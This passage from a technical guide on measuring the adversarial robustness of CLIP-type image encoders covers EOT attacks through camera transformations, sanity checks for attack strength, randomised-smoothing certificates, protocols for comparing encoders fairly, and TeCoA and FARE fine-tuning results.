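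| BPDA with imitation networks | 65.3% | 52.3% |
| Identity | 41.3% | 36.5% |
| Exact, with BPDA only where necessary | 26.1% | 25.2% |

Using the imitation networks worked less well than ignoring the transformations. One reason is that each output pixel of these networks depends only on input pixels within about 11 pixels of its own position, while a crop can move the image content much further. Rotating a 224-pixel image by 5 degrees moves its corners by about 14 pixels.

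Almost every step of the camera transformations in T has an exact gradient, and the tester should use it. The same applies to defences built from ordinary networks. The defence that fell from 69.7% to 33.7% was originally tested with BPDA, although all its steps were differentiable. Croce and colleagues used the exact gradients and averaged 200 draws per step.

### EOT as a transfer attack

More recently, Liu and Wei (2025) question whether EOT can ever find the strongest perturbation for a random system. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, they study diffusion-based purification, which adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it before classification. They point out that the attacker computes the perturbation using one set of random numbers and the defence then uses another. In effect, the attacker is attacking a different model from the one that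 will classify the image, as in a transfer attack.

To measure the mismatch, they fixed the random numbers and computed the best perturbation they could find for each setting. Perturbations for two different settings had an average correlation of only 0.08. EOT raised the correlation with the perturbation for the test setting to only 0.17.

When they used the same random numbers for the attack and the test, accuracy fell sharply:

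| Dataset and budget | New random numbers, no EOT | New random numbers, EOT | Same random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Liu and Wei call the figures in the last column the genuine robustness and attribute the rest to randomness that hides good attack directions. This goes too far for a camera, because an attacker who puts up a poster cannot know the angle of the next photograph, and that uncertainty gives real protection. Robustness against this attacker should be measured as accuracy under the single perturbation that is most effective across all of T. This accuracy is at least as high as the accuracy when the attacker knows every draw.

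Still, it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the attacker's ignorance and how much from poor optimisation. Other researchers whom Liu and Wei cite used EOT with full gradients and measured about 46% accuracy for diffusion purification on CIFAR-10, against 70.6% in the original paper. A better EOT attack might therefore give a lower figure than Liu and Wei's 59.3%, though the set-ups may differ. Liu and Wei have no data for correlations between 0.2 and 1, and they expect EOT with many more draws to lower accuracy further.

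Camera transformations should be easier to attack than purification. In a diffusion model, the random numbers caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as small changes to the image did, but two photographs of the same poster share most of their content. The tester can check this for T by drawing several transformations from it, computing a separate perturbation for each, and correlating the perturbations.

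### A sequence of checks

The quickest check is to attack and score the encoder on the same fixed draw of the transformation. Undefended CLIP has almost no resistance to ordinary PGD, so its accuracy should be close to zero. If it is 20%, for example, the likely causes are a wrong gradient through the transformation, a budget applied after normalisation, or numerical problems in the loss. More EOT draws won't fix any of these. Once this run works, comparing it with the EOT run shows roughly how much the randomness matters. For one randomised defence, Croce and colleagues measured 58.4% with EOT and 56.4% with a fixed random seed, so randomness explained little of its score.

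One test is to raise the perturbation budget, ε. Accuracy should never rise with ε, because every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. At ε = 128/255, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The encoder then has no information about the class, so its accuracy on a balanced test set can't exceed chance, which is 0.1% for 1,000 classes. If accuracy levels off well above chance, the attack is failing.

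In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that averages the encoder's vectors over noisy copies of the image, using a 50-class subset of ImageNet and a trained classification layer. With CLIP ViT-L/14, accuracy under APGD was 86.8% at an L2 budget of 0.5 and 86.2% at a budget of 16, which allows an average change of about 10/255 per pixel value. They present this nearly constant accuracy as evidence of robustness, but their attack only pushed the image vector away from its original position, without using the labels. In a separate measurement at the same budget, it reduced the vector's cosine similarity with the original to 0.5 or less for 99.4% of images. An attack that moves the vectors this far but changes almost no predictions is probably moving them in directions that don't affect the classification, so the 86.2% needs a test against an attack that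 uses the labels to cause misclassification.

The tester should double the number of steps, draws and restarts, one at a time, until the score stops falling. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a network with random noise kept about 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker optimised for a single draw of the noise, but fell to 0% when the attacker used many. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports no significant gain beyond 10 draws in a pilot study, but the right number depends on the transformations.

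A flat accuracy curve is necessary but not sufficient to show that an attack was strong enough. On Imagenette, going from 200 steps to 800 with the plain EOT loss lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, and more draws did not help. A tester could have concluded that the attack had converged, although a better loss and optimiser would have reduced accuracy to 6.3%. Testers should therefore repeat the check with a different loss and with momentum. A one-step attack that beats a many-step one is also a bad sign. This happened in the original evaluation of a defence whose accuracy Croce and colleagues later reduced from 51.0% to 3.7%.

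An untargeted attack should succeed on every image where a targeted or label-free attack does, because any wrong label counts as success. If a targeted attack makes the model classify a dog as a cat, but the untargeted attack leaves the same picture classified as a dog, the untargeted search missed a perturbation that works. With 1,000 classes, trying every target takes too long, but targeting the five or ten wrong classes with the highest similarity to the image is usually enough to expose the problem. The tester should keep the strongest perturbation found for each image, whichever attack produced it.

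An attack that does not use the encoder's gradients can help reveal whether those gradients are misleading. Perturbations computed on another encoder should be weaker than those computed on the encoder under test. Croce and colleagues noticed that the reverse was true in the original evaluation of one defence, which suggested that the defended network's own gradients were misleading. When they used more restarts and attacked the full defence directly, accuracy fell from the reported 65.1% to 12.6%.

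Gradient-free attacks test for the same fault. Square attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that raise the loss, while RayS uses only the predicted label. One defence made the model extremely confident, which flattened the loss and led to a reported robust accuracy of 79.2%. RayS doesn't use confidence and reduced accuracy to 66.6%, the same as for the undefended model. If a defence uses random transformations, these attacks must also average repeated queries. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that averaging 5 or 10 queries at a time can weaken randomised defences even when the total number of queries stays the same.

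AutoAttack needs care in transfer tests because by default it returns the original image when it fails. If the source encoder is robust, most of the returned images are therefore clean. For one defence, Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy with AutoAttack images and 52.2% with APGD images that had the highest loss, including those that had not fooled the source model.

The tester should compare the attack's success on the transformations sampled in its last few steps with its success on newly sampled ones. If success is much lower on the new ones, the perturbation fits particular angles and colours instead of the whole distribution, and the attack needs more varied samples.

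The randomised defence in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) passed most of these checks. Its accuracy was stable under 1,000 steps and 10 restarts, and gradient attacks were stronger than Square and transfer attacks. EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD, which the paper takes as a sign that the ordinary gradients were reliable. That inference looks less safe after the Imagenette result, because EOT can also add little when its loss or optimiser is poor.

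### Lower limits from randomised smoothing

Even an attack that passes every check gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A lower limit requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's prediction. For large encoders, the main practical method is randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote.

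Let p be the probability that the model chooses the winning class on one noisy copy. A perturbation δ shifts the centre of the noise by ‖δ‖, its L2 norm. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to δ separates the noisy images that the model gets right from those it gets wrong. The shift then lowers the winning class's probability to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half, and the class keeps its majority, as long as

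‖δ‖ < R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9 give a certified radius R of 0.32. The tester estimates p by sampling and uses a lower confidence bound, so the guarantee holds with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. If the bound is below one half, the method abstains. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) defines certified accuracy at radius r as the share of images that the smoothed model classifies correctly, without abstaining, and with R greater than r.

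The guarantee covers only the smoothed model. An encoder that classifies each image once, without noise, gets no lower limit from it.

Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, applied randomized smoothing to CLIP and OpenCLIP. Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies took about 67 seconds for CLIP's ResNet-50 version. The image vectors don't depend on the class sentences, so the researchers stored the vectors and needed only 1.44 seconds per picture for a new set of sentences. Their radii are measured after CLIP's normalisation, so a radius of 0.5 is only about 0.135 in pixel values. They describe CLIP's robustness on the original scale as quite limited.

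CLIP was not trained on images with strong added noise, so it classifies noisy copies less accurately. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024) therefore used a diffusion model to remove the noise before CLIP classified each copy, and adapted both models using generated images. Their paper, *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, reports accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet.

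| System | L2 budget | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without smoothing | 0.5 | 1.4% | – |
| Smoothing only | 0.5 | 16.8% | 9.8% |
| Smoothing with denoising | 0.5 | 42.6% | 34.2% |
| CLIP without smoothing | 1.0 | 0.2% | – |
| Smoothing only | 1.0 | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Smoothing with denoising | 1.0 | 31.4% | 20.6% |

For the denoised system at a budget of 0.5, the true accuracy under attack should lie roughly between 34.2% and 42.6%. The two evaluations also give different accuracies on clean images, 57.6% and 53.4%, so part of the gap is not due to the strength of the attack.

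Xia and colleagues smooth the image vector instead of the label, which gives a guarantee for any task that compares vectors. On their 50-class ImageNet test with a trained layer, CLIP ViT-L/14 had a certified accuracy of 72.6% at a budget of 0.5. For zero-shot retrieval of captions on the COCO dataset, certified accuracy was at most 9.3% across three noise levels, because many captions are close to the correct one. In the dog example, with a lead of 0.03 and text vectors whose similarity is 0.9, a guarantee requires the noisy copies' vectors to have an average similarity above 0.998 with the original. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend smoothing to models that generate text by sorting their answers into classes such as harmful and harmless. They also find that using 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual reduces the certified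 radius and accuracy only slightly.

These L2 guarantees are much too small to cover the usual L∞ budgets. For a 224×224 RGB image, a radius of 0.5 covers every L∞ perturbation only up to about 0.33/255. Covering 4/255 would take a radius of 6.1. Even if the model were right on 99% of noisy copies, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of 2.6, more than twice the range from black to white.

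The CLIP studies above also certify images without camera-induced changes. To get a lower limit under T, the tester would smooth the image after each test draw and count the draw only if the answer is correct and the certified radius exceeds the maximum length of δ after the transformation. This is currently likely to give a useful figure only for small L2 budgets, so a tester who wants both limits should add a run at an L2 budget of about 0.5 and attack the same smoothed model.

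## Putting different encoders on equal terms

A strong attack gives a usable upper limit on the robust accuracy of one encoder. The scores of two encoders can also differ for reasons unrelated to robustness, some of which affect accuracy even without an attack. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-use classes, *ATAC* reports a clean accuracy of 42.6% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, while Kim and Um report 29.5% for the same checkpoint.

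### One encoder, two clean accuracies

Kim and Um's paper and *ATAC* share thirteen datasets. On five of them, the two papers give the same clean accuracies for undefended ViT-B/32, and Kim and Um copied their comparison figures for those five from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*. On each of the other eight, the clean accuracies differ.

| Dataset | *ATAC* | Kim and Um | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
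| EuroSAT | 42.6% | 29.5% | −13.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 52.0% | 58.8% | +6.8 |
| Food101 | 83.9% | 77.3% | −6.6 |
| Caltech101 | 85.7% | 91.3% | +5.6 |
| Flowers102 | 65.5% | 63.2% | −2.3 |
| Pets | 87.4% | 85.3% | −2.1 |
| Aircraft | 20.1% | 18.2% | −1.9 |
| DTD (textures) | 40.6% | 42.1% | +1.5 |

The averages are close, at 59.7% and 58.2%, so comparing only those would hardly reveal a difference. *ATAC* follows the set-up of *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, and the clean figures in the two papers match to two decimals. The left column therefore represents a single set-up used in both papers.

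EuroSAT has no official test set. Kim and Um use 8,100 test images, and Ali (2026), in *Towards Fine Grained Adaptation*, uses 5,000. If the 8,100 images are a random selection, the split can't explain the 13-point gap, because chance moves the accuracy by only about half a point. For Cars, Kim and Um use 8,041 images, the size of the official test set. For Food101, the split probably matters. Their 30,300 test images exceed the official 25,250, so some must come from the official training set, whose labels the dataset's creators deliberately left uncleaned.

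A sample can also be unrepresentative. In a side experiment with 1,600 images per dataset, *ATAC* reports an accuracy of 68.4% for undefended CLIP on Caltech101, instead of 85.7%. Chance would explain a difference of only a point or two, so perhaps the sample left out some classes.

Prompt wording can change accuracy enough to account for gaps between papers. In tests by Zhou (2021), changing "a photo of a [CLASS]" to "a centered satellite photo of [CLASS]" raised CLIP's accuracy on EuroSAT from 24.2% to 37.6%. On Caltech101, changing "a photo of [CLASS]" to "a photo of a [CLASS]" raised it from 80.8% to 86.3%. The prompts that *ATAC* and Kim and Um describe differ only by that "a". This difference can't explain the gap between their Caltech101 figures, because Kim and Um omit the "a" and report the higher figure.

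The class names are a more likely cause. EuroSAT's own labels include "SeaLake" and "HerbaceousVegetation". OpenAI's *Prompts for Image Classification*, which contains the texts used for the original CLIP results, replaces these with "lake or sea" and "brushland or shrubland". Neither paper lists the class names it used.

Preprocessing may also contribute. EuroSAT images are only 64 pixels wide, so the software enlarges them, and CLIP seems very sensitive to fine detail in the enlarged images. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, adding random noise of at most 4/255 to clean EuroSAT images raised accuracy from 42.6% to 53.2%. The defence proposed there also scores 53.2% on clean images, since it adds the same noise to images it judges unattacked. When Kim and Um ran this defence in their set-up, it raised clean EuroSAT accuracy only from 29.5% to 30.8%.

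The published descriptions don't settle how much each cause contributes. What they do show is that a baseline from one set-up can't be compared with a defence from another. R-TPT, a defence that adjusts the prompt for each image, illustrates this:

| Source and dataset | Undefended CLIP, clean | R-TPT, clean |
|---|---|---|
| *ATAC*, Cars | 52.0% | 61.8% |
| Kim and Um, Cars | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| *ATAC*, EuroSAT | 42.6% | 21.8% |
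| Kim and Um, EuroSAT | 29.5% | 28.2% |

In *ATAC*'s table, R-TPT seems to add 10 points on Cars and halve accuracy on EuroSAT. Kim and Um find small changes on both. The most likely explanation is that *ATAC* ran R-TPT with the prompts and data files that came with R-TPT's code, but ran the baseline with different ones.

Before running any attacks, the tester should run every encoder through the same pipeline and try to reproduce a published clean accuracy for each. On several thousand images, a difference of more than one or two percentage points between the measured and published accuracy needs an explanation.

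### Resolution and the budget

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 comes in versions for 224-pixel and 336-pixel images. If an attacker can change each value by up to ε = 4/255, the total change can reach an L2 norm of 6.1 at 224 pixels and 9.1 at 336. If both versions are instead limited to an L2 norm of 6.1, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each value by only 2.7/255 at 336 pixels. The two versions therefore can't have equal budgets in both the L∞ and L2 norms.

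The tester can attack each encoder at its own input size, which measures how much change the encoder tolerates in the pixels it receives. Most published figures come from this method, so it suits comparisons with the literature. Alternatively, the tester can start from one larger photograph, which each encoder shrinks to its own size. The attack still computes a separate perturbation for each encoder, with gradients that pass through that encoder's resizing step. This shows which of two systems is harder to fool by editing the same photograph, which is useful to someone choosing between them.

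A shared size of 672 pixels is convenient because it is three times 224 and twice 336. If each encoder shrinks the image by averaging blocks of 3 by 3 or 2 by 2 pixels, the attacker can produce any allowed perturbation of the small image by repeating each of its values across a block, which stays within the 4/255 limit. Without transformations, attacking the shared image should therefore give nearly the same robust accuracy as attacking the small image directly.

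Transforming a shared photograph before resizing it for each encoder can give considerably different results from transforming each encoder's resized input. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 in a 672-pixel image shrinks to 0.01 at 224 pixels and to 0.015 at 336, because averaging nine values reduces noise more than averaging four. Adding noise of 0.01 directly to both inputs is therefore equivalent to giving the 224-pixel encoder a noisier original photograph. The same applies to blur. Transforming the shared photograph is the better choice for comparing encoders under these transformations.

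*CLIP-Test-time-Counterattacks*, the code Xing, Zhao and Sebe released for their defence, resizes images with PyTorch's bicubic interpolation and leaves its smoothing option off. This does no harm to images that are already 224 pixels wide. But if a tester uses the same function to shrink 672-pixel images to 224 pixels, the encoder receives only one pixel in nine. When the function shrinks them to 336 pixels instead, it mixes neighbouring pixels using some negative weights, which can turn changes of 4/255 into changes of up to 7.6/255. The 336-pixel encoder would then look less robust because of its resizing step. The tester should turn smoothing on and check the largest change that reaches each encoder's input.

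Very small images have the opposite problem. Xing and colleagues add the perturbation before resizing, so the attack operates on images at whatever size the data loader delivers. For a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, a budget of 4/255 allows an L2 norm of only 0.87, and enlarging the image to 224 pixels smooths the perturbation. If the loader enlarges the image first, the attacker can perturb all 150,528 values, in patterns of any fineness. These are very different attacks, but both would be reported as "ε = 4/255 on CIFAR-10". *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* notes in a footnote that preprocessing significantly affects fine-tuned encoders on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10, all of which have small images.

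### Cropping, normalisation and patches

OpenAI's preprocessing scales the shorter side of a photograph to the input size and keeps the central square. A 4:3 photograph loses a quarter of its width, along with whatever the attacker changed there. SigLIP's usual preprocessing squeezes the whole photograph into a square. This keeps the full width but makes objects narrower. Cropping every photograph to the same square before the attack removes this difference.

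Each family also normalises colours with its own constants. The standard deviations are about 0.27 for OpenAI's models and 0.5 for SigLIP, so a pixel change of 4/255 becomes 0.058 for OpenAI's models and 0.031 for SigLIP. If a tester mistakenly applied one budget of 0.058 after normalisation, the pixel change for SigLIP would be 7.4/255. Each encoder still needs its own constants because it was trained with them. Variable names in code don't always show which constants are used. For example, Xing and colleagues store OpenAI's values under the name "CIFAR100_MEAN".

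Patch size is part of the encoder and can't be equalised, but it affects how much a given T disturbs the attack. At 224 pixels, ViT-B/32 divides the image into 49 patches and ViT-L/14 into 256. A random shift of up to 4% in either direction covers a range of about 18 pixels. This can move a detail to any position within a 14-pixel patch, but to only a little over half the positions within a 32-pixel one. An attack on the encoder with smaller patches may therefore face more varied gradients and need more draws to find an equally good perturbation.

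### Precision, temperature and SigLIP's loss

OpenAI's own package loads CLIP in 16-bit precision on a GPU, while the OpenCLIP package uses 32-bit by default. A tester who runs both with default settings is therefore comparing precisions as well as encoders. For similarities between 0.25 and 0.5, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0002 apart, so two nearly tied classes can get the same score. Low precision also makes the loss saturate sooner. Computing and scoring all attacks in 32-bit avoids these problems. If the real system runs in 16-bit, the tester can score the finished images again at that precision.

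The learned temperature differs between encoders too, so the same cross-entropy attack can be weaker on one than on another. SigLIP differs further, because its training loss treats every image–text pair as a separate yes-or-no question. With a learned scale a and bias b, the probability that an image with similarity s to a text matches it is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b))).

An attack on this loss weights the classes differently from an attack on the softmax. The gradient of this loss has a weight of a·(1 − p_y) on the true class and a·p_k on each wrong class k. If p_y is 0.6 and a wrong class has a probability of 0.001, the attack pushes the true class down 400 times as hard as it pushes that wrong class up. With the softmax, the weights on the wrong classes always add up to the weight on the true class.

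The margin loss on plain similarities avoids both differences because it contains no temperature, scale or bias. A lead of 0.02 for the true class may be large for one encoder and small for another, so if the loss has a cap κ, the tester should set it separately for each encoder, for example at half the true class's median lead on clean images.

For the same reason, the size of the loss or its gradient is not a valid basis for ranking encoders. Wang, Luo and colleagues point out that logit scale, preprocessing and model parameterisation can all rescale the gradient without changing its spatial pattern.

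### Sentences and class lists

Each encoder can be tested with the same class sentences or with the ones that suit it best. Sharing sentences removes one source of variation from the comparison, but can favour an encoder trained on similar captions. TeCoA, an adversarial fine-tuning method, trains the image encoder to match attacked images with the class sentence for their true label, so an encoder trained this way has an advantage when the test uses the same template as the fine-tuning.

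The main comparison should use the same prompt sentences for every encoder, and a second run should use the sentences that work best for each one. The tester should choose these by clean accuracy on images outside the test set, because choosing them by robust accuracy would amount to adding a defence. If the ranking changes between the two runs, the difference between the encoders depends on the text as well as the image half of the model.

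OpenAI's file lists candidate prompts for each dataset, but the number varies from 34 for Caltech101 and 18 for CIFAR-10 to 3 for EuroSAT and 1 for Flowers102. Zhou replaced the words in the prompt with vectors learned from labelled images, which raised accuracy on EuroSAT to 83.5%. That result is not zero-shot, so it doesn't belong in the same comparison.

The attack has to use the same text vectors as the scoring. If the attack uses the vector for "a photo of a dog" and the scoring uses an average over 34 sentences, the perturbation targets a slightly different classifier and the measured robustness comes out too high.

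The list of classes must also match, and for Caltech101 it often doesn't. Ali counts 100 classes, Kim and Um count 101, and OpenAI's list has 102, including "background", "centered face" and "off-center face". With OpenAI's list, an untargeted attack on a photograph of a face succeeds even if it only switches the prediction from one face class to the other. The tester should use one list with identical spelling for all encoders and merge classes that a person couldn't reliably tell apart.

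### Training data and model size

An encoder that has already seen the test images, or very similar ones, probably assigns them larger leads, which are harder to overturn. The effect of familiar data is easy to see in fine-tuned encoders. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* uses TeCoA to fine-tune ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet, a small, 200-class version of ImageNet, and attacks the fine-tuned model with a budget of 1/255.

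| Test set | Undefended CLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 57.6% | 70.9% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet | 59.7% | 34.9% | 18.9% |

Adversarial fine-tuning appears to make the encoder better at everything when it is tested on TinyImageNet, but it lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by 25 points. The number of classes explains part of the difference between the two test sets, but not why clean accuracy rises on one and falls on the other. Results on any dataset used to fine-tune one of the encoders should therefore go in a separate table.

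Overlap with the original training data is harder to find. Much of ImageNet comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, traced 463,622 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images back to their original titles, descriptions and tags. Any set of captioned pictures collected from the web could include the same photographs. If an encoder was trained on a public dataset, the tester can search that dataset for near-duplicates of the test images and score again without the duplicated test images. OpenAI has not released its 400 million pairs, so the overlap for its encoders remains unknown.

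Larger encoders usually have higher clean accuracy before any defence is added, so a table that mixes encoder sizes can mislead. In Kim and Um's tests on ten datasets, undefended clean accuracy was 58.9% for ViT-B/32, 62.7% for ViT-B/16 and 69.9% for ViT-L/14. They compared defences on ViT-B/32, except for TAPT, which they ran on ViT-B/16 because its published files support only that encoder. TAPT's clean accuracy of 60.4% is 2.3 points below that of undefended ViT-B/16, but it looks like a gain of 1.5 points when compared with undefended ViT-B/32.

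Fang and colleagues use a measure called effective robustness to allow for differences in clean accuracy. They fit a curve β to a group of baseline models, predicting accuracy on changed images from accuracy on ordinary ones. The effective robustness of another model f is then

ρ(f) = accuracy of f on the changed images − β(accuracy of f on ordinary images).

A tester could apply this to the camera case, where there is no attacker, by predicting C_T from C. It is of little use under attack, because nearly all undefended encoders score zero, which leaves no curve to fit.

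"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tests whether captions make CLIP robust to sketches, unusual viewpoints and similar natural changes. It compares a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures with captions to the same model trained on the same pictures with class labels. The captions gave no extra robustness, and the variety of the training images was the main cause of CLIP's robustness. That finding doesn't cover adversarial perturbations, but tests of adversarial robustness need the same kind of controlled comparison. If a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B is more robust than a ViT-B/32 trained by OpenAI, the difference could come from model size, patch size or training data. To credit one of them, the tester needs a pair of encoders that differ in nothing else.

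### Equal attack effort

Giving every encoder 100 attack steps doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because 100 steps may be plenty for one and far too few for another. The temperature, the patch size and the smoothness of the loss all affect how quickly an attack progresses. Some comparisons also use different step counts. Kim and Um, for example, attack vision transformers with 100 steps and CLIP's ResNet-50 with 10, and list the results in one table.

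Giving each attack the same computing time is worse. ViT-L/14 has about 3.5 times as many weights as ViT-B/32 and applies them to about five times as many patches, so one pass takes roughly 18 times as much arithmetic. With the same number of GPU hours, the attack on ViT-L/14 would run for a small fraction of the steps, so ViT-L/14 would look more robust because it is slower.

Attacks with the same name may not be equally thorough either. By default, the AutoAttack function by Xing and colleagues runs two of the four standard attacks, while *ATAC* uses an extended version with six. The code by Xing and colleagues implements "CW" (the Carlini–Wagner attack) as PGD with a margin loss, which they test with an L∞ budget, whereas Kim and Um use the name for an L2 attack run for 500 steps.

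The search for a strong attack should be equally thorough for every encoder. The tester can choose the options in advance, say two losses and three step sizes, and try them all on a few hundred images outside the test set. For each encoder, the tester then keeps doubling the number of steps and draws until a doubling lowers robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point. One encoder may end up with 100 steps and another with 800, but both attacks will have met the same standard, and the tester can report both step counts.

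Running both losses and keeping the stronger perturbation for each image, as recommended earlier, can also change the ranking, as in this invented example.

| Attack | Robust accuracy, encoder A | Robust accuracy, encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 40% | 35% |
| Margin | 31% | 34% |
| Stronger of the two for each image | 28% | 32% |

Encoder A can appear more robust than encoder B when both are attacked using only cross-entropy loss. If a second loss is much more effective against A, B can come out ahead once each image is scored on the stronger of its two perturbations. Every encoder must face the same number of candidate perturbations per image, because each additional one can lower the score but never raise it. If the tester adds a special attack for A after seeing its results, the same attack must also be run on B.

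### Which images count

The tester can score each encoder on all test images, only those it classifies correctly without an attack, or only those that every encoder classifies correctly without an attack. For example, if there are 100 images, encoder A might classify 80 correctly without an attack and 40 under attack, while encoder B classifies 60 correctly without an attack and 36 under attack. Both classify the same 55 images correctly without an attack, and of these, A still gets 35 right under attack and B gets 32.

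| Images counted | Encoder A | Encoder B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 40% | 36% | A |
| Each encoder's own clean successes | 40 of 80 = 50% | 36 of 60 = 60% | B |
| The 55 shared clean successes | 64% | 58% | A |

B wins the second row only because A recognises 25 additional images, which are presumably harder, and A still recognises only 5 of them under attack. If A had failed on those 25 even without an attack, it would have scored 35 of 55, or 64%, and won. Scoring each encoder only on the images it recognises before the attack can penalise an encoder for being more accurate, so this score should not be used to rank encoders.

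Accuracy on all images is the best main score because it reflects what a user experiences and doesn't change when another encoder is added to the comparison. The shared images are a useful check. Every encoder starts at 100% accuracy on them, so any difference between encoders must come from the attack or the transformations.

However, the shared set can become very small. On Aircraft, the TeCoA encoder fine-tuned with a budget of 1/255 has a clean accuracy of 5.3%. The shared set for any comparison that includes it could therefore contain at most 177 of the 3,333 test images that Kim and Um use, and those images would be unusually easy. The tester should report the size of the shared set and choose it using untransformed images, so that errors caused by the camera still count in the score.

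Whichever images are scored, every encoder should be tested on the same files with the same randomly drawn perturbations, including the exact angle of each rotation. Using the same inputs also allows paired statistics, which detect smaller differences than unpaired ones.

### The protocol

| Item | Fixed for all encoders | Fitted to each encoder | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | same files, square crop and size, such as 672 pixels | – | file list, known overlap with training data |
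| Budget | ε in pixel values of the shared photograph | – | largest change at each encoder's input |
| Transformations | T and the test draws, applied to the shared photograph | – | C and C_T for each encoder |
| Resizing and normalisation | smoothing on | input size, colour constants | filter and software version |
| Precision | 32-bit | – | any repeat in 16-bit |
| Sentences | one shared set for the main run | best set by clean accuracy, for a second run | every sentence, both results |
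| Classes | same names and spelling | – | full list |
| Attack | menu of losses and step sizes, number of restarts, stopping rule | step size, steps, draws, cap κ | final settings, accuracy at each doubling |
| Choice of perturbation | strongest per image on the selection draws | – | accuracy for each loss alone |
| Scoring | all test images | – | score on shared successes, size of that set |

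## Results for standard and adversarially fine-tuned encoders

Nearly all published robustness figures for CLIP-type models come from attacks on a fixed image, with no camera between the attacker and the encoder. They include clean accuracy (C) and robust accuracy without transformations (R), but not C_T or R_T. They are still the best guide to which encoders are worth testing through a camera, because only the camera can protect an encoder whose R is zero.

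### Standard encoders

Larger undefended CLIP encoders also have near-zero robustness. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, attacked two OpenCLIP models, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, on ImageNet at 2/255. The attack reduced the models' accuracy from 77.2% and 77.8%, respectively, to 0.0%.

The 2024 benchmark by Wang and colleagues had already suggested that CLIP is more fragile than an ordinary classifier of the same architecture. The median perturbation needed to cause an error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.004 for a ViT-B/32 trained on labelled ImageNet pictures and a quarter of that for CLIP's ViT-B/32. Under one query-only attack at 8/255, the ImageNet classifier kept 72.0% accuracy and CLIP 41.0%. The ImageNet classifier was also more accurate on clean pictures (78.7% against 63.4%), which explains only about half of the 31-point gap.

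### How TeCoA and FARE train an encoder

At each step of adversarial fine-tuning, PGD computes perturbations against the encoder's current weights, and training then adjusts the weights so that those perturbations do less damage. TeCoA and FARE measure the damage differently.

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the classification loss and leaves the text encoder alone. Let s_k(x) be the similarity between image x and the sentence for class k. TeCoA looks for image-encoder weights that minimise

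Σ_i max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} −log [ exp(s_y(x_i + δ)) / Σ_k exp(s_k(x_i + δ)) ].

Schlarmann and colleagues see two problems with this. The loss uses only the sentences for the training classes, so the image vectors can drift relative to every other sentence. Cosine similarity also ignores a vector's length, so training can stretch or shrink the vectors without penalty. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but LLaVA uses the vectors without rescaling them, and its language model relies on the original lengths.

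Their own method from 2024, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), needs neither labels nor sentences. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, v₀, and trains the new one, v, to minimise

Σ_i max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖v(x_i + δ) − v₀(x_i)‖².

The fine-tuned encoder learns to map an attacked image to the vector that the original encoder produced for the clean image. Because δ = 0 is within the budget, the loss also keeps the clean image's vector close to its original position.

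Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if the vector moves little, its similarities to texts change little. For any text vector w, their result implies

|cos(v, w) − cos(v₀, w)| ≤ 2·‖v − v₀‖ / ‖v₀‖.

This guarantee is weak. In the earlier example, where "dog" leads "cat" by 0.03, it guarantees an unchanged label only if the image vector moves by less than 0.75% of its length. The case for FARE therefore depends on measurements.

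### Accuracy at 2/255 and 4/255

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14 with both methods, using ten PGD steps per image and two passes through ImageNet. This took about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training. In the table, the number after each name is the training budget in 255ths, so FARE-4 was trained at 4/255. The test used the two 100-step attacks described earlier. The last three columns are averages over 13 datasets not used in the fine-tuning.

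| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
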